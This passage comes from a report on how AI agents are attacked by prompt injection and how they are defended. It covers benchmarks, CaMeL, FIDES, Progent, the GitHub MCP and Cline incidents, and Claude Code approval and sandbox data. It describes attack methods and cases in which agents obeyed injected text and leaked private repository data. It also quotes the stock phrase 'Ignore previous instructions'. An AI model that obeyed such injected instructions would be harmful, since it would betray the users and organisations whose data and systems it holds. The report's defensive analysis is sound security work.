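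These are the strongest injection results OpenAI has published for a product, because the attacker was well informed and adapted to the agent. Even with no success in 100 series, the true rate could be as high as 3% per series. Human testers also found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy and retested some of the scenarios, but said it was still addressing known vulnerabilities. Exploiting these usually required a lot of preparation and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques.

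An average can also hide a weak spot. In Anthropic's desktop test, all the successful attacks against Opus 5 came from one scenario. Similarly, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks overall, but says only that the rate is below 10% for one technique, which inserts false reasoning.

The Gray Swan result has the same problem, because OpenAI's text gives one number for coding, tool use and computer use combined. If a third of the scenarios involved computer use and all the successful attacks occurred there, an overall rate of 8.5% would mean a rate of about 25% for computer use. Anthropic's separate figures for each surface show that such differences do occur.

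OpenAI also says that training with GPT-Red didn't affect the models' normal abilities, but its announcement gives no utility figures. Outsiders can use OpenAI's scores to compare models on the same test, and the recent improvement is large enough to be real. The scores don't measure how often an attack would succeed against a particular company's agent, which has its own tools and permissions.

A model's score may not carry over to the next release. At launch, GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 on the same connector test. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November and covers the new versions of Astra and Sol. GPT-6 Astra's 0.21% is therefore not evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra.

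## CaMeL and Progent: enforcing permissions outside the model

A model's resistance to prompt injection depends on its training, so OpenAI and Anthropic have to measure it again with each release. External enforcement aims to remove that dependence, so that a rule against sending files to strangers holds even when the model follows an attacker's instructions. Nasr and colleagues defeated most defenses based on prompting, training and detection with adaptive attacks, but they left external enforcement largely untested. The evidence for it is thinner, and much of it comes from static tests.

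### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", comes from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Debenedetti and colleagues. Willison (2025) explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* with an example from the paper. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

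An ordinary agent would read the notes before deciding what to do next, so a sentence in them could change its decision. CaMeL divides the work between two language models and an interpreter, which is software that runs a program one step at a time.

The privileged model receives the user's request but never the notes. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, to find the notes, extract Bob's address and the document's name, fetch the document, and send it to that address.

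The interpreter runs this program. When a step requires reading the notes, the interpreter passes them to the quarantined model, which has no tools and must answer in a set format, such as an email address. If the notes contain a hidden instruction to delete the user's files, the quarantined model may try to obey, but it has no tool for deleting them and the program contains no step that deletes files.

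An attacker who can edit the notes could instead replace Bob's address with their own. The program would then run as planned and send the document to the attacker. Separating the two models does not prevent this. Willison proposed the separation in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern, and he credits the CaMeL paper with finding the flaw.

CaMeL's interpreter therefore attaches tags, called capabilities, that record each value's source and who may read it. The address came from the notes, so it counts as untrusted too. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a policy, such as one requiring the recipient to be someone the user already trusts. If the address is unknown, the user has to approve the message.

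The document's name also came from the notes. An attacker could change it to the name of a salary file, and the recipient rule would let the email through because Bob is trusted. Stopping this requires another rule that allows the email only if the recipient already has permission to read the document. CaMeL's tags make such a rule possible, but the person writing the rules has to think of it.

### What CaMeL guarantees and what it costs

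If the policies and the interpreter are correct, nothing the agent reads can add a step to the program or send a value somewhere the policies forbid, however the attacker words the injection. Willison called CaMeL the first mitigation he had seen that claims strong guarantees. He considers a detector that catches 99% of attacks useless by comparison, because attackers will look for the 1% it misses.

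The CaMeL paper itself demonstrates gaps in this guarantee. Narisetty and colleagues describe two working side channels, ways for information to escape through a system's visible behavior. One channel uses the number of requests. If a program fetches a web page once for every unpaid invoice, the website's owner can count the invoices by counting the requests, even though no request contains that number. The other channel uses errors. If an attacker can make the program fail only when a private value has a certain property, anyone who can see whether the next step happened learns something about that value. Such channels would usually leak information slowly, so they threaten a yes-or-no fact more than a long document.

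According to Narisetty and colleagues, an agent using OpenAI's o3 model completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it, and no injection within the threat model succeeded against CaMeL. The agent with CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the agent without it. An operator could offset some of the added cost by using a smaller quarantined model. If that model runs on the user's own device, the privileged model's provider never sees the user's files.

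CaMeL reduced utility much more in other tests. It cut utility by more than half in AutoDojo's tests with GPT-4o mini, and Ma and colleagues report that it lowered utility more than any other mitigation on four of their five models. The privileged model has to write a complete program without seeing the data, and a weaker model probably makes more mistakes at this.

### FIDES: labels that follow the data

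Microsoft's FIDES lets the agent plan one step at a time. It gives each piece of data two labels (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). An integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label either marks it as public or secret or lists who may read it.

When the agent combines data, the result takes the more restrictive label. If one document has the set of permitted readers R₁ and another has R₂, a summary of both may go only to

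R₁ ∩ R₂,

the people in both sets. If Ann and Bob may read the first document and Bob and Carol the second, only Bob may receive the summary. Similarly, one untrusted email makes the whole conversation untrusted.

In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to their manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to send the newest message in the mailbox to an outside address. Once that email is in the conversation, FIDES blocks the agent from sending mail to any external address, whatever the model outputs.

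If this rule applied to everything the agent reads, one email from a stranger would block every sensitive action and make the agent nearly useless. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that CaMeL and FIDES both use the Dual LLM pattern to keep untrusted data away from the planning model. If the plan depends on something in the hidden text, a quarantined model reads the text and answers in a fixed format. For example, it may answer only yes or no, which can be wrong but can't contain a new instruction.

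Some tasks need more than that. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if a single sequence of actions solves it whatever the data contain. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences that solve the task when the data are d. The task is data independent if

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅,

where the intersection covers every possible d. Forwarding the newest email to a colleague meets this condition. Completing today's tasks in a to-do app does not, because the agent has to read the list to know what to do.

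FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo when it had suitable policies. With the policy checks off, practical attacks worked against every planner tested, including FIDES, so hiding data was not enough to stop them. With the checks on, GPT-4o completed 8% more tasks with FIDES than with a basic planner, and OpenAI's o1 completed 16% more. Hiding data therefore helped agents complete tasks under strict policies, although it reduced utility by 6.3% when there were no policies to satisfy.

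### Progent: rules for each tool call

CaMeL and FIDES require a developer to rebuild the agent or replace its planner. Progent instead sits between an existing agent and its tools and checks each call. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as a list of rules that each allow or forbid a tool under certain conditions. A rule might allow Slack messages only if the recipient is Alice. Progent applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent then receives an error message with the reason and can continue with the user's task.

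Writing a new policy by hand for every request is impractical, so a language model writes it from the user's request and a list of the tools. In one example, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first, the policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the model has to update the policy to allow the actions this requires. But one of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider, and the model might allow that as well.

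Progent compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical formulas can be satisfied. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that it allows nothing the old policy blocked. Any other change needs approval, either from a person or under a rule set in advance. So an injection cannot expand the agent's permissions without approval, even if it fools the model that writes the policy. In the AgentDojo tests, 6% of updates needed approval.

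On AgentDojo, with one static attack per case, Progent cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0% and largely preserved utility. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. In most of the attacks that still succeeded there, the attacker's tool had a name and description very similar to those of tools the task needed.

Shi and colleagues configured Progent to approve every expansion in these tests, to simulate a careless user. This makes the 1.0% more impressive, but the result does not come from the formal guarantee, which covers only changes made without approval. The policies the model wrote must have blocked most of the attackers' calls. The rate was 2.5% when the initial policy was kept throughout the task, and zero when a careful person reviewed the policies. The researchers left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent toward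 a particular hotel, because Progent does not cover that type of attack.

The Progent paper tests three adaptive attacks, including one that tells the policy model to permit whatever the injection needs. These attacks raised the success rate only slightly.

### Testing Progent on a weaker model

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated part of this work with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that served as both the agent and the policy writer. They took eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo groups, paired each task with every injection for its group, and ran the study three times. Their adaptive attack described the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already authorized, hoping the policy model would allow it. The table gives averages over the three runs, with one attempt per case.

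| Measure | No mitigation | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Utility under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The small model followed none of the injections in the office tasks, even without Progent, so those tasks provide no evidence about the mitigation and lower all the averages. Excluding those tasks, the attack success rate fell from about 39% without Progent to 6% with it, and to 4% under the adaptive attack.

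It is odd for an adaptive attack to do worse than a static one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the disguise meant for the policy model also made the injection less forceful to the agent. The 2.6% may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to Progent's strength. They used only one attack template and did not revise it automatically. In banking, the adaptive attack did better than the static one. They describe the rise as within one standard deviation, but it is 1.8 percentage points, which is more than either standard deviation (0.7 and 1.3). With only three runs, the rise could still be chance.

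Progent also made the agent much slower and less useful. The agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task and completed two-fifths fewer tasks. All of that loss came from messaging and office work, since utility in banking did not change under the static attack. A small model probably writes poor policies, which would explain why Shi and colleagues saw no such loss with GPT-4o. The researchers who ran this test work for LaunchSafe, whose security tools rely on enforcement outside the model. They therefore have an interest in Progent performing well, though they openly reported the slowdown and lost utility.

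AutoDojo gives stronger evidence that Progent holds up. In its tests on GPT-4o mini, an attacker that revised each injection several times did no better against Progent than a static attack. Ma and colleagues found that attacks generally worked better against systems in which a model makes some of the security decisions during the task. Against DRIFT, which uses a model to judge whether instructions conflict with the user's request, adapting the attack raised its success rate from 2.6% to 6.4%. Progent's policy writer is an obvious target because it is also a model making security decisions. External enforcement has so far held up much better than detectors against adaptive attacks, but nobody has yet tested it with close to the 800 attempts per scenario that Nasr and colleagues used.

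### When the plan has to change

AgentDojo makes fixed plans look more practical than they are, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks that all require this, covering shopping, GitHub and everyday errands. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's, and the agent has 33 tools instead of 20.

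Each task also includes a useful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that may tell the shopper to log in first. An agent that ignores every instruction in outside content cannot finish the purchase. Li and colleagues placed their injections where a real attacker could plausibly write, such as in an advertisement, and combined tasks and injections into 560 cases. The next table gives utility without an attack and the attack success rate per case under one static attack template.

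| Mitigation | Utility, GPT-4o | Attack success, GPT-4o | Utility, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% | 58.3% | 16.9% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |

On AgentDyn, CaMeL completed no tasks because it has to write the whole program before it can see the login page. Its zero attack success rate is therefore weak evidence of security, since an agent that can't complete tasks can't carry out much of an attack. Progent can update its policies, but with so many tools the policy model often granted the wrong permissions, and these errors accumulated until Progent blocked almost every tool the agent still needed. DRIFT kept more utility than the others, though three of AgentDyn's authors also helped design it.

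The agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, so Li and colleagues told them to finish every task without asking. The results therefore apply to agents working unattended. If a user could answer questions, the agents might complete some of the tasks they failed, but they would interrupt the user more often.

Li and colleagues conclude that training may be more practical than external enforcement, because Meta SecAlign completed 55% of the tasks with an attack success rate of 9.0%. That conclusion doesn't hold against a determined attacker, since Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search defeated the same model in almost every scenario. AgentDyn was mainly meant to measure lost utility and is good evidence about it, but it provides little evidence about security because it uses only one static template.

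### Checking answers for known secrets

External enforcement is much easier when the operator can list exactly what must not get out. In April 2026, Deep, Emmons and colleagues tested this in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* by putting three secrets, including an access token, in a chatbot's system prompt. An attacking model, acting as the chatbot's user (direct prompt injection), sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds and kept rewriting the ones that had worked best.

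The researchers compared nine configurations on Gemini 2.5 Pro. One had no mitigation, six had a single mitigation, one combined all six, and one combined all except the output filter. The filter was ordinary application code that blocked any answer containing text from the system prompt. Screening the user's messages failed after 39 rounds, written security rules after 49, marking the user's text after 84, a stated order of priority after 247, and repeating the rules at the end of the prompt after 277. Only the two configurations with the output filter had no leaks, in a reported 15,000 attacks.

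Deep and colleagues detected leaks in almost the same way as the filter did, by searching for exact text. Their count of zero leaks therefore shows that the filter blocks exact copies, but not that an attacker would fail to get the information. If the chatbot had spelled out the token letter by letter, the filter would have missed it and the researchers would not have counted a leak. They acknowledge that both checks miss reworded or encoded secrets.

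The other mitigations worked better together than the paper's conclusion suggests. Without the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks on the combined configuration leaked something, but none scored above 0.10. Leaking one exact secret would have scored 0.30, so the leaks were fragments of the prompt or the chatbot's name. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing and which the paper recommends.

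An exact check suits an access token because the operator knows every character of it and the token has no legitimate reason to appear in an answer, so the code doesn't have to judge what the user meant. Most harmful actions can't be identified by an exact match. A $500 payment to a new account could be theft or the first month's rent, and the tool call looks the same either way. For secrets, it is even safer to keep them out of the prompt. Separate software can hold the token and perform the operation that needs it, so that the model never receives the token and can't reveal it.

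### Meta's Rule of Two

A developer can also limit the damage by restricting which abilities an agent has at the same time. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises that, until injections can be reliably detected and refused, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change something or communicate externally. If the job needs all three, the agent should not work without supervision. The rule builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta" but also covers changes that send no data out of the system, such as deleting a file.

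Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, or work without access to private data. It could also read everything but send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. An agent's abilities may also change during a session. It could first browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems.

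The rule takes little effort to apply at the design stage, but it depends on the developer knowing every way the agent can communicate. Copilot seemed to satisfy it when it could read outside mail and private documents but could not send mail by itself. In EchoLeak, an image in Copilot's answer gave the attacker another way to get data out. Meta publishes no attack success rate for the rule and warns that a design can follow it and still fail if a user blindly confirms a request.

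### Who writes the rules

People have to write and maintain CaMeL's policies, which its paper lists as a limitation. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that requires end users to think about security policies. Frequent requests for approval also lead people to click yes without reading.

Progent has a model write most of the permission rules, which saves labor but means attackers can try to manipulate that model. It also lets an organization set fixed rules that the model cannot override. For example, a bank could forbid transfers above a certain amount and let the model decide which calendar the agent may read. This division seems sensible because people write only the few rules whose failure would do the most harm.

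FIDES depends on someone labeling each source of data correctly. According to Narisetty and colleagues, its deployed version treats data with a missing label as trusted, so a developer who forgets a label can remove the protection without noticing. They also point out that all these systems treat what the user types as trusted, even though users sometimes paste in text that an attacker wrote.

### When outside text must decide the action

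A user might tell an assistant to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. The user then wants a stranger's text to cause an action, which Narisetty and colleagues consider the hardest open problem for external enforcement. FIDES could limit the quarantined model's answer to a date, a time, and a yes or no. An attacker could still add a fake meeting but could not make the assistant send mail.

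Requiring a fixed format doesn't protect against AutoDojo's altered bill, because the attacker's account number has the same format as the real one. Progent checks a tool call's arguments but not where they came from, so a policy that allows payment to the account on the bill would allow the theft. CaMeL would trace the number to an untrusted file, but a genuine bill's number would also come from an untrusted file, so tracking origins can't distinguish the two. The operator has to keep a list of approved payees or ask the user about each new one.

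In Ma and colleagues' tests, Progent and DRIFT held attack success to 11% or less even when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said. This was largely because they allowed only read-only tools for many of these requests. That prevents the attacker from changing anything, but it can also prevent the agent from doing what the user asked.

An attack that uses misleading text, such as the supplier's hidden line of praise, can succeed without any forbidden action. The CaMeL and Progent papers both exclude such attacks from their goals. Progent also cannot stop an attack that stays within the user's permissions, such as one that makes a shopping agent prefer the attacker's product. Meta likewise says its rule does not prevent misinformation in an agent's answers.

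### Which of these systems are in use

FIDES has moved furthest toward general use. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that developers could add FIDES to agents built with Microsoft Agent Framework. The release doesn't show how many companies run it or how well it works for them. Microsoft has also described prototypes that add data labels to GitHub Copilot's command-line agent and to the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. One prototype is meant to stop an attack in which a stranger opens an issue in a public code repository and asks the agent to post information from a private one.

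Progent's code is public. Shi and colleagues connected it to the agent-building tools LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK, and to the coding agent OpenHands. The attack success rate fell to around 1% in each, but they ran these tests on a version of AgentDojo, not on customers' work.

Google writes that CaMeL partly inspired Chrome's User Alignment Critic. The critic uses CaMeL's separation from untrusted text but doesn't provide the same guarantee, because the critic is a language model, while CaMeL's final check is ordinary code.

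## Coding agents: approval prompts, sandboxes and recorded attacks

Few products track the origin of every value as CaMeL does. Coding agents mostly rely on two simpler measures: user approval before the agent acts, and a sandbox that limits which files and websites the agent's commands can reach.

Coding agents are unusually exposed to prompt injection. To fix a bug, an agent may read a stranger's bug report, install someone else's package, and look up an error message on the web, any of which can carry an injection. The agent often also holds credentials for the developer's code and servers, and it can use a command line to run almost any program the developer can. Nobody can list everything a hijacked model could do with a command line, whereas the designer of an email assistant can make such a list for its tools.

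### A leak through the GitHub connector

GitHub's official connector uses the Model Context Protocol to give an agent access to a developer's public and private code repositories. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) showed how a stranger could use this connector to get at private data.

A stranger posts an issue (a public bug report) on one of the victim's public repositories and includes instructions for an AI agent. Later the victim asks the agent to look through the open issues. The agent reads the instructions, opens the victim's private repositories, and copies what it finds into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository, where anyone can read it. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, Claude Opus 4 published details of the user's private projects, their salary and their plan to move to South America. Invariant Labs had set up the account and repositories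 itself, so no real user lost data.

Anthropic's safety training didn't stop the model from following the instructions in the issue. Claude Desktop, which ran the agent, asks the user by default to confirm each tool call. Invariant Labs writes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, but gives no figure.

The leak was possible because the agent could read private repositories and write to a public one in the same session. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison (2025) identified the attack as another case of his "lethal trifecta", this time within a single connector.

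GitHub could not fix this with a patch, because the connector did what it was designed to do. Invariant Labs recommends giving the agent access only to the repositories it needs and limiting it to one repository per session. The session limit would have blocked this leak whatever the model did. But it would also stop the agent from copying a fix from one project to another, and it doesn't prevent data from leaving by other routes, such as a browser. Invariant Labs offers software that enforces such limits, so its post is partly an advertisement, but a developer can get much of the same protection from an ordinary GitHub credential valid for one repository.

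### The compromise of Cline

Cline is an open-source coding agent. In December 2025, its developers added an assistant running Claude Opus 4.5 to answer new issues in Cline's repository. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), any GitHub user could open an issue, and the assistant could run shell commands while responding to it.

The developers had limited the assistant's permissions on GitHub. It could read the code and write to issues, but it could not change the code or access the credentials Cline used to publish new versions. These limits held, but they did not cover the cache that GitHub shares among a repository's automated jobs, which stores files so that jobs don't have to download the same packages every time. Any job can write to this cache, even one that its developers never set up to use it. The issue assistant shared the cache with the job that published Cline's nightly test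 version, and that job had publishing credentials. An attacker who could run commands through the assistant could fill the cache until GitHub deleted the genuine files, replace them with altered ones, and wait for the nightly job to load them.

The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and described it in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). He tested only the first step, on his own copy of the repository, with an issue title that presented installing a package as something the assistant had to do first. Nasr and colleagues' successful injections used the same approach. Opus 4.5 installed the package in every attempt, although it had the lowest attack success rate of the 13 models in Gray Swan's 2025 competition.

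The likely reason is the placement of the issue's title, which Cline's software inserted directly into the assistant's instructions. The model therefore received a stranger's words as part of its developer's request.

Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company. Cline responded only after he published his findings on February 9, removing the assistant within 30 minutes. It also began replacing its credentials but deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages, so the exposed one stayed valid. When Khan passed on an anonymous claim that the credentials still worked, Cline replied that it had revoked all of them.

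On February 17, someone used the npm token to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line tool. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that this version stayed available for about eight hours and that StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads. The only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. The damage was small because the attacker chose a harmless script, and no mitigation would have stopped a harmful one from running on the same computers.

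This was a real attack, but the evidence that it began with a prompt injection is circumstantial. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between January 31 and February 3, and he calls the issue assistant the most obvious, though not certain, way in. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* states more definitely that an attacker found Khan's test before he published it and used it on Cline. Cline explains how an injection could have exposed the token but doesn't identify the issue responsible. An injection is still by far the best explanation, since this flaw exposed the token and someone then used it.

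Cline removed the assistant, stopped using the cache in jobs that hold publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with proof of identity that GitHub issues for each release. It also decided that any future assistant of this kind would have read-only access and no shell. None of these changes makes the model harder to fool. A future assistant could still write a misleading answer if an issue contained instructions to do so, but it couldn't run a stranger's program.

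### How often people say yes

Nobody was present to approve the Cline assistant's commands. When someone is present, the approval prompt is supposed to be the last check. Anthropic has published unusually detailed data on how people use these prompts in Claude Code.

By default, Claude Code used to ask before it changed a file or ran most commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) warned of "approval fatigue", in which people who constantly click "approve" stop reading what they are approving. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accept 93% of prompts. The figure was 97% in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

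A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people are careless. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all commands. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But users may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of judgment.

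Users' settings are better evidence. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or approval prompts for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. Almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything, because a Python program can run other commands. These findings support Invariant Labs' remark about "Always Allow", at least for Claude Code a year later.

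To measure how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode's classifier received the same commands. The published counts are enough to complete the table.

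| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have raised that only to 89.6%. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. Some commands were apparently hard for both to catch, so adding a human reviewer to a classifier may help even less than their separate catch rates suggest.

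The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Reducing the number of prompts should therefore help, but not enough to make approval a reliable mitigation, since testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

The study may understate how often people catch dangerous commands, for two reasons. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and Anthropic published the result to justify making auto mode the default. On the other hand, the test commands were obviously dangerous, while injected commands often aren't. In both incidents above, the agent took steps that a developer might routinely approve, such as installing a package or opening a pull request. The catch rate for prompt injection could therefore be lower than 13.6%.

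Anthropic found a difference in the same direction in real sessions. Among sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This comparison is harder to interpret because people chose their own mode, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

In March, Anthropic reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully reviews every action, but the company's later data suggest that few people do.

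### What a sandbox stops and what it lets out

A sandbox limits what an agent can do even when the user isn't paying attention. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code's shell commands uses the operating system's security features, so the limits also apply to any program that a command starts. Commands can read and change files in the project's folder but can't modify files outside it. They can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list of approved sites and asks the user about new ones.

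The sandbox needs both limits. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send the developer's login keys to an attacker, and without the file limit, it could alter system files, escape from the sandbox and then reach any site. The agent can work within these limits without asking for approval, and Anthropic's own staff saw 84% fewer approval prompts.

In the same post, Anthropic writes that sandboxing leaves even a successful injection "fully isolated". It is more cautious in its documentation, where it warns that any sandbox with network access can still leak whatever the agent can read. If a company lets its agent connect to GitHub, as most coding agents must, the proxy can't distinguish between the agent saving its work to the company's private repository and posting the same code to a stranger's public one, because both are connections to an approved site. The package in Khan's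 test also came from GitHub, so a list that allowed the site would have let it in.

EchoLeak and the theft of files through Cowork both exploited rules that checked only the site. To close this gap, a rule has to check the account or repository as well. Claude Code's web version does this for code. Anthropic keeps the real GitHub credential outside the sandbox, and a proxy attaches it only after checking that the agent is pushing to its configured branch. Auto mode now checks whether a repository is public, private or trusted before the agent sends code there.

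Another limit of the sandbox for shell commands is that Claude Code's built-in file tools and any MCP servers run outside it, according to Anthropic. The GitHub connector is an MCP server, so this sandbox would not have affected Invariant Labs' attack. Developers can cover connectors too by running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine, but the GitHub connector would still need access to GitHub.

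A hijacked agent can also do harm without sending anything. It needs to edit the project's code to do its job, and a developer may later run that code outside the sandbox. Auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project folder because developers can review them before accepting, so this protection again depends on a person reading carefully.

Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need access to the network or the rest of the computer break the isolation. This probably explains why so many users turn off approval prompts without first setting up a sandbox.

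### Injections recorded on the web and in prompts

Several groups have tried to measure how often injections appear outside the laboratory. In the largest academic study, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino (2026) searched about half of an October 2025 copy of the public web for nearly 4,000 typical phrases, then reviewed the matches to remove articles and tutorials about prompt injection. Google published a similar search in April 2026 and also found educational material among its matches. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research group of security company Palo Alto Networks, described injections that its systems had found on websites. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026*, published in July, instead covers prompts that the company's detector examined.

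| Source | What it counted | Main result | What the publisher sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | injections on 1.2 billion web pages | 12,075, on 9,676 pages | nothing |
| Google | injections in a public web archive | 32% rise in malicious ones | AI assistants and a browser agent |
| Unit 42 | injections on websites its systems scanned | 12 cases described, no total | web filtering and AI security |
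| Check Point Research | share of prompts flagged for long injections | fivefold rise from March to May, to almost 1% | detectors and agent security |

Injections are rare on the public web, where Khodayari and colleagues found them on about eight pages in a million. Their full collection also includes about 3,300 injections from two other search services, and 54 templates account for 95% of it. Many of the injections aren't criminal. Roughly 4,000 are meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to expose automated visitors, and 1,500 to promote someone's reputation. The most common template is a request for random numbers.

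Unit 42's findings are more alarming: attackers aimed to destroy data in 14.2% of the injections. But Unit 42 rates severity by the attacker's intent, so a hidden line telling an AI to delete its database counts as critical even if no agent with a database ever reads the page. Unit 42 also found a scam advertisement with 24 injections aimed at automated ad reviewers, and said it knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked.

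Google's findings are closer to the academic ones. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's researchers, who saw few advanced attacks and concluded that attackers had not yet used published research on a large scale. Google's search excluded social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, so it missed places where strangers can easily post text.

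None of the four counts includes a confirmed success against a live product. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarized web pages. Compliance with injected instructions reached 8% for smaller models when the page arrived as plain text, but only 0.2% to 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure. Developers could reduce the risk somewhat by keeping that structure, but the trials tested the models alone, without any product's mitigations.

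### Why the counts give no success rate

Web searches for injections can't show how often attacks get past a mitigation. They count the pages that contain an injection, but don't record how many agents read those pages or what the agents did next.

A detector's log is closer to real use but has a different problem. Let a be the share of prompts that contain an attack, r the share of attacks that the detector catches, and f its false positive rate. The share of prompts it flags is

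ra + f(1 − a).

Check Point publishes only the total share of prompts flagged, which combines detected attacks and false alarms. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and raises no false alarms would flag about 1% of prompts if 1.1% of them contained attacks. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag the same share if there were almost no attacks. The log also leaves out the attacks the detector missed, which matter most for a success rate.

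For the same reason, the fivefold rise doesn't show that attacks became five times as common. Check Point might have updated its detector or gained different customers. Check Point Research also reports that prompts came to include more web pages and documents as companies adopted agents, and longer texts give a detector more chances to raise false alarms. The stable rate for short injections makes a general change in the detector less likely but doesn't rule out one that affected only long texts. Check Point Research's summary says the pattern "suggests" that indirect injection is becoming more relevant in practice, which is reasonable. The company's blog, beside a list of its products, makes the stronger claim that it has already become an "operational threat" (Check Point, 2026).

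The searches are also more likely to find crude attacks. Forcepoint, another security vendor, found the ten examples in its *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* by looking for stock phrases such as "Ignore previous instructions". The injections that defeated detectors in Nasr and colleagues' tests read like ordinary office notes, so a search like this would probably miss them.

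It would probably have missed the Cline attack too, because the title that Khan tested looked like an error message and didn't tell the model to ignore anything. The theft of Cline's token became public only because the thief used it to publish a new version under Cline's name. An attacker who quietly copied a company's private code would leave much less evidence, so the attack would be harder to count.

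## An email assistant: building evidence that its mitigations work

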